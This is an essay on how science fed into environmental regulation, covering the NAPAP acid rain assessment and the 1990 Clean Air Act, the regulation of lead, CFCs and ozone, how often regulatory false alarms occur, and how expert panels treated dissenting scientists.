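Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in June 1980. After the oil crisis of 1979, the government wanted power stations to burn more American coal, which tends to be high in sulphur, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York argued for a study involving all the relevant agencies. The law required NAPAP to find the causes and effects of acid rain, estimate the economic damage, and identify ways to limit the harm. Congress expected to have a scientific basis within ten years for deciding whether and how to control emissions.

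The programme cost more than $550 million in its first decade, over 30 times as much as the eight-year Norwegian study of lakes and forests. Its budget rose from $17.4 million in 1982 to $85.6 million in 1987. The EPA supplied about 60 per cent of the money in those years. Most of the rest came from the departments of energy, agriculture and the interior, and from NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

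These agencies kept control of their own research, and the programme's director had little power over them. They also disagreed about wording. John Malanchuk, an EPA scientist who worked on the chapter about lakes, recalled that when he made a change the EPA had asked for, the Department of Energy would object to it. The department wanted the chapter to say that acid rain had affected "some" lakes, rather than "most" or even "many".

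NAPAP soon put research ahead of assessment. In April 1987 Congress's auditors reported in *Acid Rain: Delays and Management Changes in the Federal Research Program* (General Accounting Office, 1987) that the first assessment, due in 1985, had still not appeared. NAPAP had spent $6.7 million on assessments up to 1985, about 5 per cent of its budget for those years. It had also cut back its economic work because officials thought scientific research was a better use of the money.

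The delay suited the Reagan administration, which held that the science was too uncertain to justify controls. David Schindler, a Canadian lake ecologist, argues in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992) that the slogan "not enough is known" helped both officials who wanted to postpone a law and scientists who wanted grants. Schindler was not a neutral observer, since he was one of the programme's fiercest critics and says that American politicians complained about him through diplomatic channels. But the administration's position was hard to reconcile with President Reagan's endorsement in 1986 of a report in which American and Canadian envoys called acid rain a serious problem.

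### What counts as an acidic lake?

NAPAP released its interim assessment on 17 September 1987. J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had come from the timber company Weyerhaeuser to direct the programme in 1985, had heavily revised an earlier draft. The executive summary concluded that "some lakes and streams in sensitive regions appear to have been acidified". It predicted no abrupt change in lakes, crops or forests at current pollution levels, and described lakes in the Northeast as unlikely to acidify much further in the near future.

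According to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*, environmental groups said the summary distorted the three scientific volumes behind it, but they did not criticise the volumes themselves. Canada's environment minister called the assessment "voodoo science".

Much of the scientific dispute was about how to define an acidic lake. On the pH scale, 7 is neutral and each step down means ten times as much acid. The assessment called a lake acidic if its pH was 5 or lower. Studies in Scandinavia, Canada and the United States had already found biological damage in lakes below about pH 6.

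Schindler's own group had added acid to a whole lake in Ontario, lowering its pH from 6.5 to about 5. Minnows and sculpins declined at about pH 5.6, according to the National Academies, and lake trout declined the following year at nearly the same level. By the end, the lake had lost about a third of its species without crossing NAPAP's threshold for an acidic lake. A bog lake with a natural pH of 5 would have counted as acidic, even if pollution had never changed it. The experiment was probably less harmful to fish than real acid rain, because acid poured straight into a lake does not pass through soil and pick up aluminium.

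The survey figures that Kulp later published show how much depended on the threshold.

| Region | Lake area below pH 5 | Lake area below pH 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adirondack Mountains, New York | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Northeast | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Upper Midwest | 0 | 2 per cent |

Measuring lake area also made the problem look smaller than counting lakes would have. In NAPAP's final figures for sensitive regions, 4 per cent of lakes were acidic but only 2 per cent of lake area, which implies that the acidic lakes tended to be small. The survey left out lakes of less than four hectares.

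The assessment also contained little about Canada, which received much of the American pollution. Canadian government scientists estimated that about 100,000 lakes in Ontario and Quebec had a pH below 6. NAPAP replied that only about 2 per cent of lakes in eastern Canada were below pH 5, a lower threshold, so both figures could be correct.

NAPAP had a reasonable defence of its definition. It said it had wanted an inventory of lakes that were currently acidic, whatever the cause, and that a change in a lake's chemistry or wildlife was not necessarily damage. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had used the same cut-off, and the full chapter on lakes also gave results for pH 5.5 and 6. But readers of the summary wanted to know how many lakes acid rain had harmed, which an inventory of acidic lakes cannot show.

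More seriously, Schindler says the interim assessment left out studies of fossil algae in lake mud that showed Adirondack lakes had become more acidic during the 20th century. Researchers had already presented these results at international meetings.

Kulp resigned soon after the release. His successor, the meteorologist James Mahoney, remembered a White House official asking him to "get this thing out of the newspapers and off the television". Schindler reports that a NAPAP representative later retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

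### Kulp's case against a crash programme

Kulp still thought his critics were wrong. In *Acid Rain: Causes, Effects, and Control* (Kulp, 1990), he argued against the bills then before Congress.

Kulp argued that pH 5 was a natural threshold because a lake loses its capacity to neutralise acid at roughly that point, and few fish species can maintain a population below it. Even before industry, rain in temperate forests had an average pH of about 5, so many lakes on hard rock must always have been below pH 6. This is a good reason not to count every lake below pH 6 as damaged. But Kulp also wrote that most sport fish tolerate a pH above 5.5, which suggests that a threshold of 5 misses some lakes where acidity harms fish.

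Kulp had better evidence for his claims about plants. Crops grew normally in experiments with rain ten times as acidic as rain in the eastern states. Surveys of eastern forests found that natural causes could explain any regional decline, except possibly among red spruce high in the northern Appalachians. Those high-altitude spruce forests made up less than 0.01 per cent of the forest east of the Mississippi.

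Kulp then compared costs with benefits. NAPAP had estimated that restoring every Adirondack lake that had lost its fish to acid would be worth $1 million to $13 million to anglers. He extended this estimate to the whole country and got at most about $100 million, roughly the price of one large scrubber. The administration's bill would cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year. He preferred setting stricter limits for new power stations and requiring old ones to clean up or close after about 40 years, which he thought would eventually solve the problem at almost no net cost.

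His conclusion would have been hard to dispute if fishing had been the main benefit. But he acknowledged that people also valued clear views and worried about effects that nobody had quantified. He noted that experiments on people had found health effects from acid droplets only above 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, whereas regional air contained 1 to 10. He called for more research but judged the health effect probably "not very significant".

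### The final assessment and the 1990 law

Under Mahoney, NAPAP opened its work to outside reviewers and printed their criticisms in its public drafts. The final reports ran to more than 6,000 pages and reversed several of the interim conclusions. NAPAP now accepted that lakes begin to lose species below pH 6. One of its 1990 science volumes, cited in *Proposals for Changes to Maine Water Quality Standards*, put the first losses of invertebrates at pH 6.5.

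The mud studies showed that most of the Adirondack lakes with an original pH below 6 had acidified during the 20th century. The timing matched acid rain better than changes in land use. The power industry's research institute had started this work, so the strongest American evidence on lakes, like the British evidence, came partly from the industry that the rules would affect.

The problem was still smaller than many campaigners had feared. Within sensitive regions, 4 per cent of lakes and 8 per cent of streams were chronically acidic. Schindler notes that acid deposition could explain only a third of the fish losses in the Adirondacks, where other causes included the introduction of foreign species.

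Both sides could therefore find support in the results. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) said in June that the report contained "something to upset everyone". When NAPAP issued its final draft, the Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reported that both supporters and opponents of steep cuts had embraced it.

Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments in the autumn of 1990, and President George H. W. Bush signed them in November. NAPAP published its Integrated Assessment, the volume meant to help Congress choose between policies, in 1991.

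The law permanently capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations at 8.95 million tons a year from 2010, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. The government gave each station a certain number of one-ton allowances, which it could use, save or sell. Suppose one station can prevent a ton of emissions for $200 and another for $800. If the first prevents an extra ton and sells the allowance to the second for $500, each is $300 better off and total emissions stay the same.

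### Did the programme influence the law?

Milton Russell, in *NAPAP: A lesson in science, policy*, judges that the programme's influence on the law was "virtually nil". The timing supports his view, since the Bush administration proposed its cut of 10 million tons in 1989, before NAPAP had compared the options. NAPAP's elaborate model of how pollution moves through the air was not ready in time either. Schindler adds that the model hardly improved on a National Academy of Sciences committee's 1983 conclusion that local differences in emissions mattered little when managing a whole region.

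Others give the programme more credit. Arthur Johnson's *Confronting Acid Rain* describes the law as the programme's legacy, and NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* (2005) states that research in the 1980s "culminated in" the law. But NAPAP had an interest in claiming credit, and the law could have followed the research without being caused by it.

Oppenheimer and colleagues, who interviewed participants and searched the archives, make the more limited and more convincing claim that the research and some of the models affected the law indirectly and informally, although the published assessments did not. This is plausible because officials could consult scientists and use draft results long before the last volume came out. Reason's article shows that the main findings were public months before the vote.

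NAPAP probably helped officials work out some of the details, but there is little sign that it persuaded Congress to act. The change of president seems to have mattered more. Members introduced acid rain bills every year in the 1980s, and all failed, partly because the regions could not agree on who should pay. Reagan opposed the bills, but Bush sent Congress one of his own.

NAPAP may have delayed the law. In 1985 seven acid rain researchers, among them Schindler and Michael Oppenheimer, reviewed several assessments and found a broad consensus that acid rain was causing damage in the United States. But while NAPAP was running, opponents of controls could say that the research wasn't finished. They might have found another argument without the programme, so nobody can say how long any delay was.

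### Why so much research produced so little advice

Russell blames the failure on weak assessment, late and unclear communication, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation of the issues. He recommends that future programmes give assessment the same priority as research and treat research as a resource for decision-makers rather than an end in itself.

Each agency in the programme funded the science that interested it, and hundreds of researchers outside government followed their own specialities. When Malanchuk was asked whether people had simply taken the money to do the science they loved and worried about the assessment later, he said, "Sure, of course." The programme settled on a framework for comparing policies only at the last minute, when it had to combine studies that had not been designed to fit together.

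Some useful research would have cost little. Schindler's team acidified a Canadian wetland for years using pumps that ran off a garbage tractor. The experiment cost less than $50,000 to build and less than $100,000 a year to run. In 1988, NAPAP started a watershed experiment with a budget of several million dollars, then cancelled it within months. It also ran no long-term study of how fast lakes were changing, although the rate of change was one of the main points in dispute.

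The economic gap probably mattered most. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, praises NAPAP's science but finds key gaps in the costs and benefits most relevant to policy. Because the programme put no monetary value on most of the possible harms, the few it could price, such as lost fishing, were given too much weight.

### What happened after 1990

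Emissions fell further than the law required. According to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress 2011* (2011), power stations emitted 5.7 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2009, 64 per cent less than in 1990. Other clean air rules contributed to the later reductions.

NAPAP put the cost of the cuts at about $3 billion a year, less than half of the original estimates. Low-sulphur coal became widely available, scrubbers cost less than forecast, and trading let companies make the cheapest cuts first. Kulp had warned that nearly a third of utilities would have to raise their rates by 20 per cent. The average price of electricity, after inflation, was about the same in 2009 as in 1990, although some customers may well have paid more.

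Kulp was partly right about the chemistry. He predicted that halving emissions would reduce acid deposition by only about 30 per cent, because clouds do not convert all the sulphur dioxide into acid. By 2009 emissions from all sources had fallen by 59 per cent, and the sulphate in rain and snow had fallen by 42 to 44 per cent across most of the East. Sulphate therefore fell by less than emissions, as he predicted, but by more than the roughly 35 per cent that his ratio implied.

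Lakes recovered more slowly than either side had expected. Kulp thought their chemistry would settle at a new balance in less than a decade. Schindler expected a faster recovery than NAPAP's models predicted, because lakes in Canada and Scandinavia were already improving. In 2005, ten years after the first limits took effect, NAPAP reported that some lakes and streams were only beginning to show signs of recovery. By 2008 many of the monitored lakes and streams in the East could neutralise more acid than in 1990, but many were still too acidic for some of their wildlife. NAPAP concluded that the most sensitive lakes and forests would not recover fully without further cuts in emissions.

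The programme had hardly studied the law's largest benefit, which turned out to be fewer early deaths. Sulphur dioxide forms fine sulphate particles in the air, which Kulp had discussed mainly as a cause of haze. After large health studies linked fine particles to early death, reducing these particles accounted for most of the law's estimated benefits. NAPAP valued the health gains at $170 billion to $430 billion for 2010 alone. EARTH Magazine's *Neutralizing the rain* cites an EPA estimate of 20,000 to 50,000 lives saved a year. If avoided deaths account for nearly all of the health gains, the two estimates imply a value of about $8.5 million per life.

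People can reasonably dispute that value, and the number of deaths comes from statistical models. But the law's costs would exceed its benefits only if the lower estimate were more than 50 times too high. The test in the first section weighs a rule's cost against the probable harm. By that test, a 10 per cent chance that fine particles did this much damage would have justified the law, even at Kulp's highest cost forecast, adjusted for inflation. Congress did not have these figures in 1990 and passed the law to protect lakes and forests, but most of the measured benefit was to people's heart and lung health.

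### The four questions in 1990 and about 2005

| Question | 1990 | About 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | Agreed for sensitive lakes and streams; no sign of harm to crops; little evidence on most forests | Agreed for lakes, sensitive forests and human health |
| What causes it? | Agreed that sulphur from power stations was the main cause; some lakes naturally acidic | Agreed; more concern about nitrogen, most of it from sources other than power stations |
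| How large is it? | 4 per cent of lakes and 8 per cent of streams in sensitive regions acidic; health effects thought small or unknown | Health damage thought far larger than damage to lakes; lakes slow to recover |
| What would a remedy cost? | Forecasts of $4 billion to $7 billion a year | Well below the forecasts |

Experts broadly agreed on the hazard to lakes and its cause before the law passed, as the linear model predicts. But they had already agreed on much of this in 1980, so a lack of consensus does not explain the ten-year wait.

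The law contributed most to experts' later knowledge of cost. It required power stations to measure and report their emissions, and trading gave each ton of emissions a market price that anyone could compare with the forecasts. The law contributed much less to the discovery about health, which depended on medical research into fine particles from many sources.

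## Did regulation wait for consensus or help create it?

The American acid rain law of 1990 followed broad agreement that sulphur from power stations was harming lakes. Governments adopted the other rules earlier in the scientific debate, without waiting for experts to agree on all four questions.

### Five rules compared

The table compares expert opinion in the year of each rule with opinion roughly a decade later. It covers the first federal or international limits on each pollutant, plus the Montreal Protocol, which went much further than the ban on CFC sprays. For the Protocol, the later year is 1992 because experts had by then settled most of their disagreements from 1987.

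| Rule | Year | Is there a hazard? | What causes it? | How large is it? | What would a remedy cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health limits on lead in US petrol | 1973 | Disputed at everyday levels | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed |
| | 1985 | Agreed for children | Mostly agreed | Partly known | Mostly agreed |
| US ban on CFC sprays | 1978 | Plausible | Partly agreed | Disputed | Agreed to be low |
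| | 1988 | Agreed | Agreed for the Antarctic hole | Disputed | Agreed to be low |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Mostly agreed | Mostly agreed, except for the hole | Disputed | Disputed |
| | 1992 | Agreed | Agreed | Partly known | Mostly agreed |
| European 30 per cent sulphur cut | 1985 | Agreed for lakes | Mostly agreed for lakes | No agreed measure | Partly agreed |
| | 1994 | Agreed for lakes | Agreed for lakes | Mapped, with simplified measures | Mostly agreed |
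| US acid rain law | 1990 | Agreed for lakes | Agreed | Known for lakes only | Disputed |
| | About 2005 | Agreed, including for health | Agreed | Thought far larger | Agreed to be below forecasts |

The rule on leaded petrol came before experts agreed on any of the questions. The ban on CFC sprays came when they agreed only on what it would cost. By the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol, most experts accepted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they disagreed about how much would be lost and what replacing CFCs would cost. For acid rain, agreement on the damage to lakes and its cause came before regulation in both North America and Europe, although Britain held out.

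Experts had not settled the size of the hazard in any of the five cases. Even before the 1990 law, surveys had counted the acidic lakes but could not detect the harm to human health that later made up most of the law's estimated benefits. Under the linear model, regulators wait until they have at least a rough idea of the hazard's size. If governments had insisted on a reliable estimate, they would not have adopted any of these rules when they did.

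Cost explains some of the differences. The lead limits and the ban on CFC sprays looked cheap to the officials who adopted them. Experts agreed on more about acid rain, but Congress took ten years to act on it, and forecasts of the cost ran to billions of dollars a year. This pattern fits the comparison of *pH* with *C* in the first section, since a cheap rule is worth having even when the hazard is doubtful. The Montreal Protocol fits less well, because governments signed it while many still expected substitutes to be expensive.

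### Four ways a rule can produce agreement

A rule that changes people's exposure can work as an experiment. As refiners used less lead, the lead in Americans' blood fell, and the claim that exhaust hardly mattered became very hard to defend. This is the strongest evidence that regulation helped create consensus, although part of the decline happened because drivers bought new cars. But such an experiment is useful only if the damage responds quickly. If a CFC lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere, roughly 90 per cent of it will still be there ten years after all emissions stop, so nobody in 1978 could have tested the ozone theory by banning CFCs and waiting for the results.

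Treaties can also fund measurement. In Europe, members of the air pollution convention funded a shared monitoring network and mapped critical loads because the treaty and its governing body called for this, so the link to later agreement is well documented. However, the members secured the network's funding a year before they agreed to cut any emissions. Governments that cannot agree on limits may still agree on monitoring, so this benefit does not depend on regulating the pollutant.

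Firms that expect a ban have a reason to find out what the alternatives cost. CFC producers dropped research on substitutes when the prospect of regulation faded in the early 1980s, then spent more on substitutes after the Montreal Protocol. The later increase would prove little by itself, but the earlier halt makes it more likely that the treaty caused it.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that a rule makes companies less inclined to deny the hazard. Grundmann suggests that the American spray-can ban had this effect indirectly. American producers complained that the ban gave their European competitors an unfair advantage, which an international treaty would remove. He thinks this "may explain" why the producers reconsidered their opposition to controls in 1986. But that was eight years after the ban, and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 is another obvious explanation.

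Grundmann gives the ozone hole more weight in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. There he points to a full-page advertisement from 1975 in which DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. He argues that this public promise later bound the company. Kehoe had made a similar promise for Ethyl in 1925, yet the makers of lead additives were still fighting the limits in 1985. Promises and rules don't reliably end an industry's resistance, and the evidence for this fourth effect is little more than the order in which events happened.

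### Ambitious ozone rules and modest climate policy

*Ozone and climate* (Grundmann, 2006) argues that governments acted more boldly on ozone than on climate change, the opposite of what we would expect if consensus drove regulation. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs while the science was uncertain. Ten years later, despite much wider scientific agreement on climate change, industrial countries promised in the Kyoto Protocol to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of only 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. IPCC scientists had estimated that stabilising the climate would take a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of more than 60 per cent. The United States then withdrew from Kyoto, and the Paris agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target.

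Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, attributes the difference between the ozone and climate cases to public expectations and pressure from leading countries. Before the Montreal Protocol, American officials courted the press and sent scientists abroad to argue for controls. American environmental groups campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. According to Grundmann, the United States faced no comparable foreign campaign over climate change.

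His figures on press coverage give this explanation only limited support. In the weeks before the Montreal Protocol, the German press carried two reports on the subject, while the *New York Times* alone carried eight, which fits the greater American enthusiasm for a treaty. But around the Kyoto conference, the *New York Times* published 53 articles on the greenhouse effect, the *Financial Times* 55 and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* 50. American coverage was as heavy as European coverage, yet the United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

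A simpler explanation is that CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, complained of "revisionists" who dismissed Montreal as an easy victory with no relevance to climate change. Grundmann agreed with him in 2002, pointing out that CFC producers had also insisted there were no affordable alternatives. Six months before the signing, he added, the chairman of the talks, Winfried Lang, had thought a cut of more than 10 to 20 per cent within a decade was impossible. By 2018 Grundmann had largely changed his mind. Five companies in four countries had dominated CFC production, whereas nearly every industry and household emits greenhouse gases. He now judged the climate problem bigger "by several orders of magnitude" and wanted people to stop talking loosely about learning from Montreal.

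The later view is more convincing. Climate scientists agreed that warming was real and that people were causing it, but they disagreed about its size. For decades the usual estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC narrowed this range substantially only in 2021. Experts also disagreed about the cost of replacing fossil fuels. Ozone and climate therefore looked similar on the first three questions and very different on the fourth, the cost of the remedy. On this view, the comparison shows that agreement on a hazard and its cause is not enough to produce strong rules when the remedy is expensive, but it gives no reason to think that agreement is useless.

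Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, argues that innovation preceded the ozone treaty and that cheaper clean energy will likewise have to precede effective climate agreements. Grundmann's earlier paper describes the opposite order, with alternatives reaching the market only after producers had to give up CFCs. Each is right about some products. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants existed before any ban, but industry commercialised many of the new refrigerants and solvents only after the treaty.

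The prospect of an expensive rule can also make governments argue about the science. Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* draws on records of negotiations between governments at the IPCC and finds that states try to shape the panel's statements of consensus to suit their bargaining positions in the climate talks. Science and policy influence each other here, as co-production implies, but this does not necessarily bring governments closer to agreement.

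### Expert networks and later assessments

Peter Haas, who advises scientists to reach consensus before they talk to policymakers, gives experts a larger role in ozone regulation than Grundmann does. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he attributes much of the treaty's timing and strictness to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence, values and policy goals. Its members informed governments and manufacturers, persuaded individual officials and gained control of some decision-making channels. Haas thinks their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the choices facing everyone else.

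Grundmann replies that, strictly speaking, no such community existed before the joint international assessments. There were only a few outspoken scientists, and many colleagues regarded Rowland as an extremist. Lovelock, who had opposed early controls, told Grundmann in 1995 that without Rowland's "missionary" campaigning the public and politicians would probably never have taken the problem seriously. Watson also doesn't fit easily into a community defined by shared policy goals, since for years he refused to say publicly what governments should do.

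Both accounts rely on interviews conducted after the treaty, when people knew which side had won. Haas could be right about the network's influence even if Grundmann is right that there was no general consensus, because a small network can persuade a government while most of the field is undecided.

The dates fit Grundmann's account better up to September 1987 and Haas's better afterwards. Governments signed the Protocol before anyone had established the cause of the ozone hole, but DuPont agreed to give up CFCs only after the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

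Edward Parson, another historian of the ozone negotiations, writes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that countries reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent in 15 years. He attributes this to the rapid tightening of the original treaty's controls and the innovations that followed, rather than to the original controls themselves. He gives a central role to the panels that assessed alternatives with the help of industry experts. His chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) also describes major changes in scientific understanding after 1987.

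Grundmann's best example is therefore only partly a case of ambitious policy without consensus. Governments agreed to a large cut in CFCs while the science was uncertain, but they agreed to eliminate them only after scientists had identified the cause of the ozone hole and engineers had shown that a phase-out was feasible. Growing scientific agreement helped produce the stricter rule.

### How common are false alarms?

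Historians study leaded petrol, CFCs and acid rain partly because the hazards were real and governments eventually regulated them. This selection makes early regulation look wiser than it may be in general. It also makes co-production look better supported than it is, because continued research on a real hazard will usually persuade more experts whether or not governments regulate it.

A fairer test would include rules against hazards that turned out not to exist. When the European Environment Agency prepared the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, its editors asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner took up the question in the second volume (2013), drawing on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

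The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and turned to individual studies only if there were no reviews. Their published list divides as follows.

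| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain; ozone depletion |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu; saccharin; food irradiation; southern corn leaf blight |

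Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Four false alarms in 88 cases is a small number, particularly since critics of regulation had chosen most of the cases. But it is not an error rate. Among the cases that were either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If every unsettled case had been regulated and later proved harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. The list also doesn't cover rules that nobody criticised.

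In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007), the main published critic, welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but rejects the criteria. He argues that Hansen and Tickner labelled many uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it.

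Some of their choices are debatable. They classed genetically modified organisms as unsettled, although the World Health Organization and national academies have endorsed the safety of approved crops for consumers. Doubts about ecological effects might justify that classification. Their definition also leaves out rules that addressed a real hazard at far too high a cost. They counted acid rain as a real hazard because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly mountain spruce. Kulp accepted that this damage was possible but still thought the proposed controls were a waste of money.

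### Swine flu and saccharin

The American swine flu programme of 1976 is the best-known false alarm on the list. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and its timing fitted several theories about when the next pandemic was due. In March, President Gerald Ford called in the country's leading experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

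Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of those patients had died. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the press accused the government of incompetence. The government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

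The original decision is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent, ignoring side effects. The more serious mistake was to neglect a cheaper option. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although some officials thought distribution would take too long. A small British trial then found that the virus caused only minor symptoms in volunteers, but the programme went ahead.

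Waiting for consensus would not have prevented this false alarm, because the experts President Ford consulted already agreed. Most specialists also agreed in 1960 that leaded petrol was safe. Experts can wrongly agree that something is dangerous or that it is safe, especially when they have not examined the alternatives.

Saccharin is a closer parallel to the pollution cases because it involved a binding rule on manufacturers. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism in rats did not appear to operate in humans, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. The rule had lasted 23 years, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch unnecessary rules quickly. It did less harm than it might have, because people could still buy saccharin and the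 warning encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Hansen and Tickner also credit the rule with prompting much of the research that followed, which would mean it helped create the consensus that it had been unnecessary.

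## Dissenting scientists: who was right and how panels treated them

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so a regulator wants to know which dissenters to take seriously. Leaded petrol, acid rain and ozone depletion each had prominent dissenters, who thought their colleagues were either underestimating or exaggerating the hazard.

### Patterson's two panels

In 1970 the EPA paid the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on airborne lead. The Academy's staff asked people they knew and trusted to suggest committee members. The staff did not choose Clair Patterson, who had shown that typical lead levels were far from natural. Needleman, who admired Patterson, names three other experienced scientists the staff passed over, all more worried about lead than most specialists. A staff member told *Science* that two of the three might have disrupted the committee's work.

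The consultants included Kehoe and a colleague from his laboratory, three scientists from DuPont and one from Ethyl. One of the DuPont scientists had claimed for years that tetraethyl lead was harmless, and the committee asked him to draft the section on that family of additives. When critics objected, a staff member replied that experts served as individuals, regardless of who employed them.

The panel reported in 1972 that no conclusive data linked lead in blood to air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. The lead industry advertised this as a clean bill of health. But Bridbord and Hanson recall that the EPA did not base its health assessment on the report, because so many contributors had ties to the oil and additive companies. The Academy had lost the confidence of the agency that paid for the work by leaving out the dissenters and bringing in the industry.

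The Academy put Patterson on its next lead panel, which reported in 1980. He disagreed with that panel too, and it printed his dissent as a separate chapter. He argued that modern people carried so much lead that it was very probably damaging their cells, and that calcium-dependent processes were especially vulnerable. He wanted industry to stop making lead-dispersing products as soon as feasible.

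Patterson's chapter has held up much better than the 1972 report. The national fall in blood lead showed that lead from petrol mattered far more than the first panel had allowed. In 1988 two researchers found that lead activates a calcium-dependent enzyme at lower concentrations than calcium does. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) combined seven long-term studies covering 1,333 children and found no safe threshold. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of only 1.9.

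None of this was available in 1980. Even Needleman called Patterson's inference about cells "semi-scientific". Patterson also wrote that it was "intrinsically wrong" to mine lead and spread it around people, a moral judgement that no later study could confirm.

### The charges against Needleman

Needleman's 1979 study of milk teeth put him at odds with the many doctors who doubted that lead harmed children who seemed well. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist, criticised the study in print in 1981. An EPA advisory committee reviewed the criticisms and asked for a reanalysis of the data. Needleman produced two reanalyses and an EPA office produced a third, and all three confirmed the link between lead and IQ.

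The dispute revived in 1990, when the federal government sued three companies over lead pollution at Midvale, Utah. Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, were witnesses for the defence and spent two days examining Needleman's printouts. After the case settled, a lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont sent their written criticisms to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. Needleman's *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992) lists three main charges.

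- **Confounding.** He had not properly allowed for other influences on children's intelligence.
- **Selection.** He had chosen his cases in a biased way. Ernhart told Education Week (1992) that he had left out about 100 children.
- **Multiple tests.** He had run so many comparisons that some would show a link by chance.

The last charge is the easiest to check. At the usual 5 per cent level, 11 comparisons should produce about 0.5 false positives on average. Needleman found significant effects on 9 of the 11 items in the teachers' ratings of behaviour. Chance is a poor explanation for that, although confounding could have affected all the items together.

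In October 1991, on instructions from NIH, the University of Pittsburgh told Needleman that it was looking into the charges. A preliminary panel found no evidence of fraud but could not rule out misrepresentation. Needleman demanded an open hearing, nearly 400 scientists signed a petition supporting him, and the university agreed to the hearing. There he showed that every analysis began with the same computer instruction, which excluded children with head injuries, diagnosed lead poisoning or a home language other than English. This was evidence that he had applied the rule consistently, but not of when he had chosen it. Scarr, who had earlier said the data had been "massaged, to put it mildly", now agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no misconduct.

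Most of these details come from Needleman. *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, which gives his accusers' side, criticizes him for answering investigators with sarcasm and innuendo. The federal verdict was less favorable to him than the university's. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reported that the Office of Research Integrity cleared him of misconduct but found that he had misdescribed his methods and misplotted some graphs. It told him to publish corrections. His critics had found real errors, but these did not overturn his main result, which other researchers had replicated more than a dozen times by 1992.

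By then Ernhart was the dissenter. She helped plan the pooled study of 1,333 children and contributed data to it, then withdrew as an author. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (Ernhart 2006), she objected to the study's conclusion about the lowest doses. That conclusion depended on 103 children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms, and 67 per cent of them came from one study in Rochester, New York. Only one of the four measures of exposure gave a significant result for this group.

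Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that she had agreed in advance to rely on the measure most closely related to IQ. They had also shown that leaving out the Rochester data reduced the overall effect by only about an eighth. But that check covered all the children, so it does not fully answer her point about the 103 children. Her objection is reasonable, and it concerns much lower lead levels than most American children had when she first criticised Needleman.

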